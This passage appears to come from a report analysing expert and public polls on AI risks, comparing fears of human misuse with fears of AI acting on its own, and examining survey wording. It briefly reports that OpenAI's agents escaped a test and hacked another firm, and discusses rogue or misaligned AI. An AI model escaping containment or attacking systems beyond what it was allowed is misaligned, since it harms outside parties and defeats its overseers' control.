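| Society and environment | Power centralization; inequality and unemployment; devaluation of human effort; competitive dynamics; governance failure; environmental harm |
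| AI system safety | Misalignment; dangerous capabilities; lack of robustness; lack of transparency; AI welfare; multi-agent risks |

Respondents chose the three causes of harm between 2025 and 2030 that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralization with 23.5% and disinformation with 22.1%. Dangerous capabilities tied at 21.6% with loss of consensus reality, meaning that people no longer agree on basic facts.

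Random choices would have given each risk about 12.5%. Only three of the 24 options belong to the "malicious actors" group, and two of those three made the top five. Together, those two drew 48.9 points, nearly double the 25 expected by chance. In this panel, both outranked misalignment and "inequality and unemployment", the option closest to job loss, neither of which made the top five.

The share of experts who chose misalignment may understate fear of losing control of AI, because an expert with that fear could instead choose dangerous capabilities, which covers misaligned systems as well as malicious people. Loss of human agency and multi-agent risks might also have attracted some of these experts. Fears about information were also split, between disinformation and loss of consensus reality. Between 22.1% and 43.7% of experts chose at least one of the two, depending on how many chose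 both, so this combined worry could have been well ahead of weapons.

The order within the top five is also fragile. Although 272 experts took part, no whole number of people out of 272 gives 21.6%. All five percentages fit a group of 213, close to the 214 experts who completed all three rounds. If 213 experts answered, 57 chose weapons and 46 chose each of the two risks tied for fourth place, a difference of only 11 people. The panel also wasn't a random sample of experts, because they could nominate themselves, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that those who did may be unusually worried.

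The experts don't seem to have simply voted for their own specialties. In the panel, 46% claimed expertise in misalignment, compared with 31% in weapons and cyberattacks and 29% in power centralization. The most common specialty, lack of transparency (60%), didn't make the top five either.

### Why the severity ratings gave a different order

To rate severity, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), by how likely each seemed over the next five years. "Substantial" harm, the middle level, could mean up to 99 casualties. "Catastrophic" harm could mean over a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. The figures below are for a scenario in which governments and companies take no additional measures against AI risks.

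| Risk | Chosen in top three | Average severity |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 26.8% | 3.49 |
| Power centralization | 23.5% | 3.47 |
| Disinformation and influence | 22.1% | Outside top five |
| Loss of consensus reality | 21.6% | Outside top five |
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.6% | 3.49 |
| Competitive dynamics | Outside top five | 3.49 |
| False information | Outside top five | 3.44 |

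One reason for the difference is that only specialists in each risk, between 34 and 163 people, rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may have stood out to people who didn't specialise in them, and that experts may have weighed concerns that the severity scale didn't fully capture. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy, and very different events had to count as equally severe.

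Competitive dynamics probably got fewer picks for another reason. The term refers to a race in which developers or states release unsafe systems to get ahead, so much of the harm comes from other risks on the list. An expert who fears the race can rate it as very severe but, with only three picks, may choose a risk it could lead to, such as AI-enabled weapons.

An average can also hide how bad the worst outcome might be. If one expert is certain that a risk will cause substantial harm, and another sees equal chances of negligible and catastrophic harm, both give it an average of 3. False information and dangerous capabilities had nearly equal averages, but experts put the chance of catastrophe at 12.8% for false information and 21.5% for dangerous capabilities. People who choose their greatest worries may give more weight to the worst case, which would help explain why dangerous capabilities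 made the top five and false information didn't.

The severity order isn't much firmer than the order of the picks, since only 0.05 points on a five-point scale separated the top five. Experts also saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophe from 18 of the 24 risks, so that threshold excludes only six. Asking for three choices forces people to be more selective. Saeri and colleagues preferred this method to a complete ranking because ranking 24 risks is hard and gives unreliable results near the bottom. In pilot tests, experts also found it artificial to rank beyond the first few.

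A pick doesn't record how strongly someone feels, so a risk that terrifies a minority can look the same as one that the same number of people find slightly worse than the alternatives. This matters for misalignment, which some experts thought unlikely but potentially "rapidly catastrophic", while others doubted that AI could have goals of its own. Experts put the chance of catastrophe from it at about 17% without additional safeguards, roughly the same as for competitive dynamics, and at 9% with practical ones. Almost three-quarters of those who answered left even the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, out of their top three.

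### Where experts and the public part ways

The public and the experts differ most clearly on fraud. It led the JL Partners poll, and Americans also put scams near the top when Clearer Thinking asked them to rate each concern separately, so its high rank with the public doesn't depend on the pick-list format. The experts ranked fraud and scams outside the top five, even though about a third of the panel claimed expertise in them.

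The public's and experts' answers may differ partly because of how the questions were worded. JL Partners asked about "falling for" a fraud, which can happen to anyone, while the experts had to consider harm to the world. *America's AI Fears Exposed* cites an FBI report of nearly $900 million in losses from AI-related crime in one year. That is "severe" on the experts' financial scale, but losses would have to be more than a hundred times greater to count as catastrophic. It can be reasonable to fear both losing your savings and mass casualties, but a public poll will tend to bring out the first fear and an expert panel the second.

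One expert chose biased decisions, scams using cloned voices, and AI-enabled misinformation rather than the most extreme dangers, saying that these harms were already happening and didn't depend on speculative breakthroughs. That reasoning is close to the public's apparent priorities.

It's harder to tell whether experts worry more about weapons than the public does. Neither American survey that asked people to pick their biggest worries has a published figure for weapons, so the public may not have been able to put them first. Anthropic's rating survey included terrorism, which worried fewer people than job loss, but it didn't ask anyone to choose between the two.

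Job loss came third in the Statista survey, only five points behind the leading concern, but inequality and unemployment missed the experts' top five on both measures. Even so, it was one of only five risks for which the experts still saw more than a 10% chance of catastrophe if governments and companies took practical precautions. The experts were considering only the next five years, which may have lowered its ranking, whereas a worker asked about AI replacing millions of jobs can worry about an entire career.

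## Polls that set human misuse directly against AI acting on its own

A Quinnipiac University poll released on September 30, 2026 asked Americans which of two AI risks concerned them more, whereas the expert panel chose from 24. That makes it the most direct test of whether people fear misuse more than loss of control. The poll's published summary words the options as "AI being used by humans to do harm to humanity" and "autonomous AI agents doing harm to humanity". Misuse led by 52% to 33%, while 2% expected no harm to humanity and 12% gave no opinion. Among people who chose one of the two risks, the split was about 61% to 39%. Misuse would still lead by 52% to 45% if everyone without an opinion had chosen autonomous agents.

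Quinnipiac presented the two fears more evenly than Anthropic did in its list, by attaching the same phrase, "harm to humanity", to both options. Some respondents may still have pictured phone scams under one and a robot uprising under the other, but nothing in the wording suggested that contrast.

### How 73% can fear for human survival

In the same poll, 73% of Americans were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival. This is compatible with only 33% putting autonomous agents first, because someone can be concerned about survival and still find misuse more worrying. The table shows one way 100 people could have answered both questions. Only the totals come from the poll, and the third column includes rounding.

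| | Misuse worries them more | Agents worry them more | Neither, or no opinion | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned about human survival | 36 | 30 | 7 | 73 |
| Not concerned, or no answer | 16 | 3 | 8 | 27 |
| Total | 52 | 33 | 15 | 100 |

In this example, 36 of the 52 people who put misuse first are also concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The real number could be higher or lower, but it must be at least 25, or nearly half of the 52. Only 27 people in 100 expressed no concern about survival, so even if all of them put misuse first, the other 25 who did so must have been concerned.

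The survival question also doesn't specify how the threat would arise. A terrorist who uses AI to design a virus threatens human survival too, so some respondents may have had misuse in mind for both questions. The questions may also differ in time frame, since the survival question is about future systems and the summary of the two-way question mentions no date. Someone could expect criminals to do more damage this year and autonomous machines to do more in 2050.

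A lower-ranked fear can still matter to someone. For example, Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), worried most about job loss, including losing his own job to self-driving trucks. He also brought up *The Terminator*, in which robots kill people, and said that people relate to it.

Most people who put misuse first also supported controls on AI developers. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require these companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development. The remaining 14% could account for at most 14 of the 52 points for misuse, so at least 38 points, or almost three-quarters, came from supporters of such standards. In addition, 30% of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another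 47% favoured slowing down.

### The same order when people rate each harm

A CBS News/YouGov poll conducted September 16–18, 2026, asked separately about people misusing AI and AI acting on its own. Majorities worried about each, but more people worried about misuse. The poll had a margin of error of 2.5 points. CBS News's written account gives no percentages for either fear, so it supports Quinnipiac's ranking but doesn't show how large the gap is.

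The agreement is useful because the two formats count different people. Suppose that, of 100 people, 55 worry about both harms, 15 only about misuse and 5 only about AI acting alone. Misuse would score 70 and AI acting alone 60. The 55 people add equally to both scores, so misuse would lead only because more people worry about it alone. Quinnipiac's question also made people with both worries choose one, and misuse still came first.

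The polls also described the AI differently. Some respondents may not have understood the technical phrase "autonomous AI agents", but CBS News used plainer wording: "AI models" that "act on their own". Unfamiliar vocabulary is therefore unlikely to be the only reason loss of control came second.

A lack of news about the dangers of advanced AI doesn't explain the result either. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, two days after the CBS News interviews, 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for slower development and more oversight, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. However, both comparisons come from the same country and the same unusual month.

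### Harms that fit both options, or neither

A criminal might tell an AI agent to break into a hospital's network and leave it to find a weakness, copy the patient records and demand a ransom. Here a human is using AI to do harm, and an autonomous agent is also doing harm. A respondent who fears exactly this could choose either of Quinnipiac's options, and the result wouldn't show whether they chose it because of the criminal's role or the agent's autonomy.

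Other harms fit neither option well. The Straits Times reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked another firm. In a case like that, the company hasn't used AI to do harm, so a respondent who blames its carelessness has no obvious choice. They might pick humans, because people built and ran the system, or agents, because nobody ordered the attack.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 69.5% of Americans agreed that using AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes, while 51.7% expected valuable ones. The question covered a narrower subject than Quinnipiac's and described a much milder harm. Still, the result suggests that many people expect AI to cause harm that neither a person nor an AI intends.

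The "humans" option is also broader, since it includes criminals, terrorists, armies, companies and governments, whereas "autonomous AI agents" is a single kind of culprit. A respondent afraid only of Chinese cyberattacks and another afraid only of bank fraud would both choose humans. Many people do seem to worry about foreign governments, as CBS News' *New poll shows Americans are worried about AI harm before midterms* reports that a large portion of Americans believe other countries could use AI models to harm humans.

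Asking people to choose between the two dangers is still reasonable, because people raise them separately when they explain in their own words why they consider AI unsafe. Civiqs' *Public Perceptions of AI* (2025) sorted Americans' reasons for calling AI unsafe into categories, with one for malicious use by bad actors and another for AI becoming autonomous. But the 61–39 split does not mean that the public is divided into two camps.

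### Earlier and British questions

Older surveys compare the two fears less directly. In an earlier British survey by the research company Public First, unemployment ranked highest among several specific risks from advanced AI, with 49% calling it important. More dangerous military robots followed at 39%, and 29% chose an advanced AI trying to take over or destroy human civilisation. These figures add up to more than 100%, so respondents could choose more than one risk.

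Military robots are the closest of these items to misuse, because armies would use them to kill on purpose. Their 10-point lead over an AI takeover is consistent with Quinnipiac's result. But a robot can also malfunction or turn on its operators, and respondents who feared that would have chosen the same item. The British results therefore give some support to the American ranking, but they don't come from a question that clearly separates the two fears.

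### Familiar dangers and dreaded ones

People may rank misuse first because they have seen it before. People tend to judge an event more likely when examples come easily to mind, a tendency psychologists call the availability heuristic. They can easily recall examples of fraud, propaganda and spying, but few have seen a machine act against its owners' wishes except in films.

Anthropic observed that the five most common fears in its survey, which included criminal use and surveillance, were near-term and concrete, and that each had a precedent in an earlier technology. Automation, for example, had already put people out of work. This fits the account above, but harms with precedents may also seem more likely, more urgent or easier to picture, so the pattern can't show that familiarity itself causes the worry.

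Dupont, Ali and colleagues (2024), in *What does the public think about AI?*, came closer to testing whether familiarity alone decides which AI risks worry people most. They asked Americans which risks they were familiar with and how worried they were about them. Unemployment was the most familiar risk, but misinformation was the most worrying. Public First found a similar mismatch in Britain, where people were most familiar with unemployment but most worried about fake images or videos made to hurt someone's reputation. Familiarity alone therefore doesn't explain the order of worries in either poll.

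This counts against the simplest version of the explanation, but another version could still be right, because knowing about a risk differs from having seen it happen. Millions of people know rogue AI as a story from *The Terminator*, and one American in the 2024 survey cited the film as a reason for caution. But a fictional example may carry less weight with people than a real precedent.

Experience with AI doesn't always make people worry about it, however. Anthropic asked people how much it would disrupt them if AI became unavailable the next day. Only about a fifth of those worried about becoming dependent on AI expected significant disruption, compared with about a third of those who weren't worried. People who already relied on AI were thus less likely to fear dependency. But dependency is not a form of misuse, and heavy users may worry less simply because they like AI more.

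Research on risk perception also gives a reason to expect the opposite ranking. Psychologists in the tradition of Paul Slovic found that people tend to rate a hazard as riskier the more they dread it. People tend to dread dangers that seem uncontrollable and potentially catastrophic, which describes a rogue AI better than credit card fraud. If dread shaped views of AI as strongly as it shaped views of nuclear power, people might be expected to rank loss of control first.

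Polls may not measure dread well. In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) distinguish what people think about something from how they feel about it and how they act. In a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI, they found that the vast majority measured thoughts and beliefs. Quinnipiac's word "concerned" could mean either a judgement or an emotion. Someone who loses sleep over rogue AI but considers misuse the more serious problem could honestly choose misuse.

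### Does misuse simply seem more likely?

People may put misuse first because they think it is more likely. Criminals already use AI, while an AI turning on humanity may seem remote. CBS News's account fits this explanation because it describes people as worried that models *will* act on their own or *will* be used to harm others. Someone who thinks a machine takeover would be terrible but is unlikely might say they worry about misuse but not about AI acting on its own.

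Many Americans still take the idea of hostile AI seriously. Dupont and colleagues asked Americans to suppose that someone developed a superintelligence, an AI far more intelligent than any human, within thirty years. About 47% thought it would probably seek power for itself, and 40% thought it would probably try to destroy human civilisation. Only about 30% thought it would probably radically accelerate economic growth.

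These answers are conditional on superintelligence arriving, which people may doubt or expect only in the distant future. In the same survey, 55% expected an AI as smart as a human by the end of the 2030s, and only around half expected a significantly smarter one by the end of the 2040s. Someone could find a hostile superintelligence quite plausible and still worry more about being scammed in the near future. 22% of respondents saw more than a 10% chance that superintelligence would cause human extinction in the next 100 years.

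It is therefore plausible that people worry more about misuse partly because they think it's more likely, but these surveys don't test that. They measure worry about one harm, misuse, and the perceived likelihood of another, a hostile AI. Testing the explanation would require asking the same people how likely each harm is, how bad it would be and how much it worries them. If people who considered both harms equally likely and equally bad still worried more about misuse, likelihood couldn't be the whole reason.

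### Distrust of people

Another possibility is that Americans distrust the people who control AI more than they distrust the machines. They do distrust the industry. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% had not much, and 24% had some or a lot. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how the technology is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution, compared with 43% for independent experts.

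This distrust could just as easily increase the fear of losing control. A company may recklessly build an AI that escapes, or release it too soon out of greed. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm to society, which could include harm from both misuse and loss of control. Quinnipiac's overall figures are consistent with every respondent who put autonomous agents first also distrusting the industry's leaders.

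Americans often fear misuse by people other than AI executives. When Dupont and colleagues asked who might use AI to manipulate people, respondents were more worried about criminals, terrorists and foreign governments than about domestic politicians. Republicans were more worried than Democrats about criminals using AI and about government surveillance, while Democrats were more worried about personal deepfakes. Supporters of Joe Biden and Donald Trump each tended to think misinformation would help the other side in the 2024 election.

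These answers suggest that people fear particular outsiders and opponents more than they distrust humanity in general. That could lead more people to choose misuse as the greater concern when the alternative is AI acting on its own, because each respondent can picture a different enemy. This explanation of Quinnipiac's gap is conjecture, since none of these surveys measured trust in people and in machines on the same scale.

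Quinnipiac could test part of the distrust explanation with its existing data, because it asked the same sample about trust in AI leaders and about which danger is greater. If distrust explains why people choose misuse, misuse should have a larger lead among those with no trust at all than among everyone else. A similar lead in both groups would point to another cause.

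## Answers in people's own words, and AI's place among other public issues

When Pew Research Center asked Americans to explain in their own words why they considered AI risky, more mentioned human control of AI than deliberate misuse. Quinnipiac's two-way comparison gave the opposite order. The difference may come partly from how Pew sorted the answers and what it had asked earlier in the survey.

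*How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 adults, conducted June 9–15, 2025, using a panel recruited by random sampling of home addresses. In the survey, 57% rated the risks of AI for society as high or very high, and Pew then asked 1,515 of these people for their main reason. The table shows the most common categories of answer, taken from Pew's list of questions and results, *American Trends Panel W173* (2025).

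| Main reason for rating the risks as high | Share | Largest groups of answers within it |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion of human abilities and connections | 27% | Dependence, laziness or thinking less, 22% |
| Less accurate information | 18% | Hard to tell what is real, including deepfakes, 11%; misinformation, 6%; AI mistakes, 3% |
| Human control of AI | 17% | AI taking over, 9%; no control over AI, 8% |
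| People using AI for bad purposes, such as scams and hacking | 11% | |
| Job loss | 9% | |
| Distrust of AI or technology companies | 9% | AI is unproven, 6% |
| Safety, privacy and cybersecurity | 5% | Privacy and security, 3% |
| No answer | 16% | |

Pew asked for one main reason, which may explain why only 9% named job loss when 65% of Americans saw a high risk of it in the October 2026 poll. Pew also asked only people who already rated AI's risks as high, so the 9% corresponds to about 5% of all adults.

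### How sorting the answers changes the order

The "human control" category covers more than AI acting on its own. Kennedy and colleagues illustrate it with a man in his sixties who wrote that "society will be too slow to regulate and control AI", which doesn't mention machines resisting their operators. The narrower category of AI taking over drew 9%, and the two-point gap between it and the "bad purposes" category could be chance. Even "taking over" is ambiguous, since some people may only have meant that AI is turning up everywhere.

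Answers about misuse fell into at least two categories. Pew put scams and hacking under "bad purposes" but deepfakes under the accuracy of information, although people often make deepfakes to deceive or humiliate someone. At least 15% of respondents must have mentioned deepfakes, misinformation or trouble telling what is real, because AI mistakes can account for only 3 of the accuracy category's 18 points. If Pew had counted all of these answers as misuse, the misuse total would have been between 15% and 28%, depending on how many people also mentioned bad purposes. Human control, at 17%, might then have come second.

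That regrouping would overstate concern about misuse, since some of those answers were probably about honest confusion. But the boundary is hard to draw. One man feared deepfakes, warning that criminals could use AI to fake people's faces and voices, and Kennedy and colleagues present his answer as an example of bad purposes.

Pew also asked 421 people who rated AI's *benefits* as low for their main reason. The most common answer was again the erosion of human abilities, at 32%, while 7% each named loss of human control, use of AI for bad purposes, and job loss. These answers don't suggest that people think of loss of control more readily than misuse, or the reverse.

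Earlier questions in the survey may have prompted some answers, even without a list of options. If Pew published its questions in the order it asked them, it had already asked respondents how important it was to be able to tell AI-made pictures from real ones, how much control they had over AI in their lives, and how concerned they were that people would get worse at doing things on their own. Those subjects closely match the three most common categories in the table. None of the earlier questions that Pew published mentioned crime or job loss. This doesn't prove that the earlier questions produced the ranking, since Pew presumably asked about those subjects because people care about them. Pew could test this by asking half of a new sample the open-ended question first.

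### What Claude users brought up

Job loss came well ahead of misuse in a much larger set of open-ended answers, from people who use Anthropic's chatbot. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview in which a version of Claude asked the questions. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* covers 80,508 of these interviews, from 159 countries and in 70 languages. Claude also sorted the answers, and could put one person's answer in several categories. The average person raised 2.3 concerns, including:

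- unreliability, such as invented facts and fake citations, 26.7%
- jobs and the economy, 22.3%
- human autonomy, including AI making decisions without oversight, 21.9%
- loss of thinking skills, 16.3%
- misinformation, 13.6%
- surveillance and privacy, 13.1%
- malicious use, such as fraud, hacking and weapons, 13.0%
- existential risk, including uncontrollable or misaligned AI, 6.7%

Malicious use drew about twice as many mentions as existential risk, which fits the usual order. But both fears also appear under other headings. A worry about propaganda could fall under misinformation, and a worry about AI acting without permission could fall under autonomy. Combining autonomy and existential risk would give a category with between 21.9% and 28.6% of users. That is more than malicious use alone, but possibly less than malicious use, surveillance and misinformation combined.

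Anthropic's figures vary with how answers are counted. When asked about their concerns, 27% of users raised unreliability, but 37% discussed it as a harm somewhere in the interview. For job loss, the second figure was lower, with 22% raising jobs and the economy as a concern and 18% discussing economic displacement, a narrower subject that leaves out some worries about inequality and wages.

These respondents are Claude users, and their worries reflect that. Of the 37% who discussed unreliability, about four in five had seen it themselves, compared with fewer than one in four of those who discussed displacement. More users complained that AI was too restricted (11.7%) than brought up existential risk. People who have never had a chatbot refuse a request would be unlikely to think of complaining about restrictions.

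Interview participants also first described what they would want from AI if they could wave a magic wand, and later answered whether AI could develop in ways contrary to that vision or their values. Someone who has just described a reliable assistant may then think of an unreliable one. Anthropic acknowledges that the sample and question order may have affected the results.

The number of interviews doesn't solve these problems. Social Science Space's *Qualitative Researchers Point Out The Limitations of AI’s Contributions* (2026), a response to Anthropic's claim to have run the largest study of its kind, describes qualitative research as useful for understanding people's lived experiences. The interviews include many such experiences, including that of a writer who lost work to AI, but they don't show how common each fear is among people who don't use Claude.

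### Harms that don't come to mind

When people answer an open-ended question, they can only name harms they have noticed or heard about. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 American participants scenarios about an imaginary chatbot called Waso. In one, the user asks it for recipes for a friend with a nut allergy. The 24 scenarios covered 12 ways AI can fail or cause harm, including malicious use.

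Participants were widely aware of failures they could see in a chatbot's answers, such as made-up facts, but often unaware of problems that begin with the developer, such as how a company collects and uses data. If few people mention data collection in an open-ended survey, it may be because they don't know about it, and they might be quite worried once someone explained it. The same could be true of misalignment, which also begins in development, although the study's results on data collection don't establish that.

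People also raised a wide range of risks in response to the scenarios, whereas earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a few. They may find it easier to think of risks in a specific situation, such as one involving a dinner guest with an allergy, than when asked about "the risks of AI" in general.

Privacy and surveillance came first when Americans wrote statements about AI and voted on one another's statements. Dale, Narayanan and Megill, in *Understanding Americans’ Views on AI*, recruited over 1,000 people for this online deliberation, using quotas for traits such as gender and region. Their slides name no sponsor. They used a version of Polis, software the Computational Democracy Project created for group decision-making, according to the scholarly article *Computing Consensus*.

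After privacy, participants treated regulation, deepfakes and misinformation, job displacement, and education as the most important topics, in that order. Conflict and existential risk also appears as a heading in the slides but is not among the top five. The exercise falls between an open-ended question and a list, because participants wrote about 1,000 statements but the organisers supplied about 150 to start the discussion. If many of the organisers' statements concerned privacy, they could have helped put it first. The second topic, regulation, is a remedy and not a harm, so someone who wanted it might have had fraud, job loss or rogue AI in mind.

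Recent news can also change which harms people think of. Pew's respondents and the Claude users answered before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked another firm. If people mentioned that incident today, Pew's researchers would have to decide whether to count it as "AI taking over" or "scams and hacking".

### AI among other national problems

People answering any of these questions know that the subject is AI. To measure how much AI matters to them politically, pollsters have to ask about it alongside other issues. Issue salience is how high an issue ranks among everything voters care about. A fear about AI can be very common even when AI as a whole has low salience.

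The polling company Gallup uses an open-ended question to measure which issues are on people's minds. About 90 years ago, George Gallup first asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country, according to Newsbomb's *Gallup*, a Greek news report. In 2025, Gallup put a similar question to people in 107 countries. On average, 23% named the economy, more than twice as many as named work, politics or safety, the next most common answers. AI was therefore not among the top four. In the United States, about a third named politics and government, according to AP's *Americans are exceptionally anxious about their political system, new Gallup polling shows* (2026).

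At the end of October 2026, American voters' top three issues for the midterm elections were the economy, healthcare and the war with Iran, and AI was still not among them (Saad, 2026, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*).

Polls may count some worries about AI under other issues. If a voter loses a job to software and names unemployment as the biggest problem, a pollster will probably file the answer under jobs. But people who fear future job losses don't necessarily see unemployment as a pressing problem now. Pew Research Center's *Appendix* (2026) reports that 36% of Americans called unemployment a very big problem in April 2026, up from 25% in February 2025. But about twice as many (73%) said the same of the cost of healthcare.

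### Expecting extinction without making it a priority

The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between May 29 and June 3, 2026, on both their belief in an AI catastrophe and whether they considered AI a top issue. Jain reports in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* that 27% thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. Only 6% listed AI as one of their two top issues, and 25% thought extinction likely but did not list AI. The other figures in the table are calculated from these three percentages, so rounding could shift each by a point or so.

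| Of 100 voters | AI in top two issues | AI not in top two | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think extinction from AI is likely | 2 | 25 | 27 |
| Don't say it is likely | 4 | 69 | 73 |
| Total | 6 | 94 | 100 |

About 7% of voters who thought extinction likely put AI in their top two issues, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else. Rounding could account for that difference, so the poll provides no evidence that expecting extinction makes people much more likely to treat AI as a priority. Of the 6 voters in 100 who prioritised AI, about 4 did not call extinction likely and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs or children's safety.

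The title's claim that these voters "don't care" goes too far, because respondents could choose only two issues. Someone who ranked AI third, behind the economy and healthcare, would not count towards the 6%. Voters who give AI low priority don't necessarily oppose regulating it, either. They can want the independent safety standards that most Americans favoured in Quinnipiac's poll and still choose a candidate based on another issue, such as the price of insulin.

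Any ranking of AI harms is also limited in what it can show about elections. The 6% of voters who put AI among their top two issues includes everyone who chose it for any reason, whether fraud, unemployment or loss of control. Even if misuse were the main reason for all of them, only 6% of voters would have had it in mind when choosing.

### An earlier poll on extinction and everyday worry

A similar gap between belief and worry appeared in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, polled 2,444 American adults online and weighted the results to represent the country. It asked them to choose the most likely cause of human extinction. Only 4% chose AI, while 42% chose nuclear war. AI also ranked below climate change, an asteroid impact and a pandemic.

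When Rethink Priorities asked about AI on its own, 22% of respondents thought it at least moderately likely to cause extinction within 50 years, and 9% within 10 years. Most people who took the possibility seriously therefore thought something else was more likely to cause extinction.

The Argument's 27% is higher than either of those figures, but it comes from a different question put to registered voters. The 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in October 2026 were answering yet another question. The newer polls show that belief in the danger is widespread, but not how much it has grown since 2023. They also didn't repeat the choice between AI, nuclear war and other causes, so the 4% may be badly out of date.

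That choice also produced an unusual difference between the parties. About 6% of Republicans and 3% of Democrats chose AI, whereas in the October 2026 poll more Democrats than Republicans saw a high risk of extinction from it. Opinion may have changed, but the format could also be responsible, because Democrats in 2023 were far more likely than Republicans to choose climate change, which meant they couldn't also choose AI.

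When Rethink Priorities separately asked people how much they worried in daily life about AI's negative effects, 72% said little or not at all, and fewer than 10% said a lot or more. Around the same time, YouGov found that 46% were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race. People can sincerely tell a pollster that extinction concerns them even if they rarely think about it.

Expecting AI to do more harm than good was more closely linked to daily worry than expecting extinction was. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find harms such as job loss easier to imagine, or may feel more able to do something about them. The Argument similarly found that expecting extinction made little difference to whether voters prioritised AI.

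Timing may be another reason. Someone who expects extinction in 40 years may reasonably want the next Congress to deal with healthcare first. The Argument could test this by asking voters when they expect the catastrophe. If those who expect it within ten years are no more likely to prioritise AI, timing can't be the main reason.

Jain thinks the danger remains theoretical for voters until it affects their own lives. As evidence, The Argument points out that in most industries voters opposed a ban on automation, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI. In the same discussion, Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that it would take a crisis to make AI a higher priority for voters. Jain compared the situation to abortion. Polls had shown that ending *Roe v. Wade* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once it happened. The comparison works for mass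 layoffs or a major cyberattack, because voters could react afterwards, but not for extinction.

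## How the list of options and its wording change the order

In February 2026, electricity bills seemed to have overtaken job loss as Americans' biggest worry about AI. Draeger (2026) reported in *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* that 29% were most concerned about higher electricity costs, 24% about blackouts and 21% about job loss. This was surprising because the amount of electricity AI needs had come last of five concerns in the Reuters/Ipsos poll of August 2025.

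The question was about data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI systems. Public First surveyed 2,093 adults online on January 16–19 for the news organisation POLITICO. The percentages are the shares who chose each option as the main drawback of building data centers in the United States, according to *What do people know about data centers?* (Plautz and Marshall, 2026). Someone who expects AI to cause mass unemployment might not blame the buildings for it, especially since supporters gave job creation as a top reason to build them locally. The poll therefore shows people's objections to data centers, but not whether they fear AI's effect on their bills more than its effect on jobs.

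Job loss ranked fourth at best on this list, not third. Viral Trends Report's *Data centers are a growing political issue* (2026), a repost of a POLITICO article, gives 23% for the cost to taxpayers. Those four shares add up to 97%, so if everyone had chosen one drawback, only about 3 points would have been left for the rest of the list, which included noise and damage to the environment. Respondents could therefore probably choose more than one, in which case the 29% who chose electricity costs didn't all consider them their biggest concern.

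People aged 18 to 24 gave a different order. More of them chose job losses (30%) than electricity prices or blackouts. This may be because many people that age don't yet pay household bills but are looking for a first job.

### Electricity on other lists

Electricity costs also led in a summer 2026 I&I/TIPP poll that asked people which impact of a large data center near their community would concern them most (Issues & Insights, 2026). Given six possible answers, 37% chose higher electricity costs and 21% chose greater demand on the electrical grid. These answers overlap, because greater demand can raise prices. A single option about electricity might have drawn about 58%.

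Cost was less prominent in other surveys. Gallup found that half of those who opposed a local data center cited its drain on resources, 22% quality of life and one in five higher costs, according to Semafor's *Data centers are wildly unpopular, poll shows*. The "resources" category included energy use, so some of those who cited it may also have been thinking of their bills. The Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports polling in which many Americans cared more about effects on community life than about power bills.

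In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,531 people, 77% were worried AI would make electricity more expensive, with similar shares in both parties (Reuters, 2026). In the August 2025 poll, 61% were concerned about the amount of electricity AI needs, and 77% were concerned about political chaos caused by rivals of the United States, the top concern in that poll. A question about price reminds people of their own bills, while one about quantity might make them think of power stations or the climate. But the change in wording may explain only part of the 16-point difference, because data centers became a campaign issue in the ten months between the polls.

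### Preventing "catastrophic outcomes"

The AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that campaigns for caution about AI, also reported an unusual result in 2023, when it announced that Americans' top priority was preventing dangerous and catastrophic outcomes from AI. The wording of a similar item in its California poll suggests that this refers to misuse, although it could also be read as loss of control.

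In the AI Policy Institute's *Poll Finds Majority of Californians Back Safeguards on AI Usage*, 71% called preventing catastrophic outcomes "including biological terrorism and cyberattacks" a top priority, the highest share for any item. Biological terrorism is misuse, and most people probably think of cyberattacks as something criminals or foreign governments do. Fewer respondents, 61%, gave top priority to preventing AI from causing human extinction, an item that did not say who would be responsible, and 60% gave it to requiring safety audits. These shares add up to far more than 100%, so respondents could choose several top priorities.

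The word "catastrophic" also gives the item an advantage over harms of unspecified size. Job loss can mean a few redundancies or the end of paid work, but a catastrophe is terrible by definition. Extreme wording seems to have had the opposite effect in Anthropic's survey, where rogue AI destroying civilization came last. The results may differ because people who are asked what worries them can dismiss an extreme event as unlikely, while people who are asked what to prevent may consider even an unlikely catastrophe worth some effort.

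### Who wrote the list

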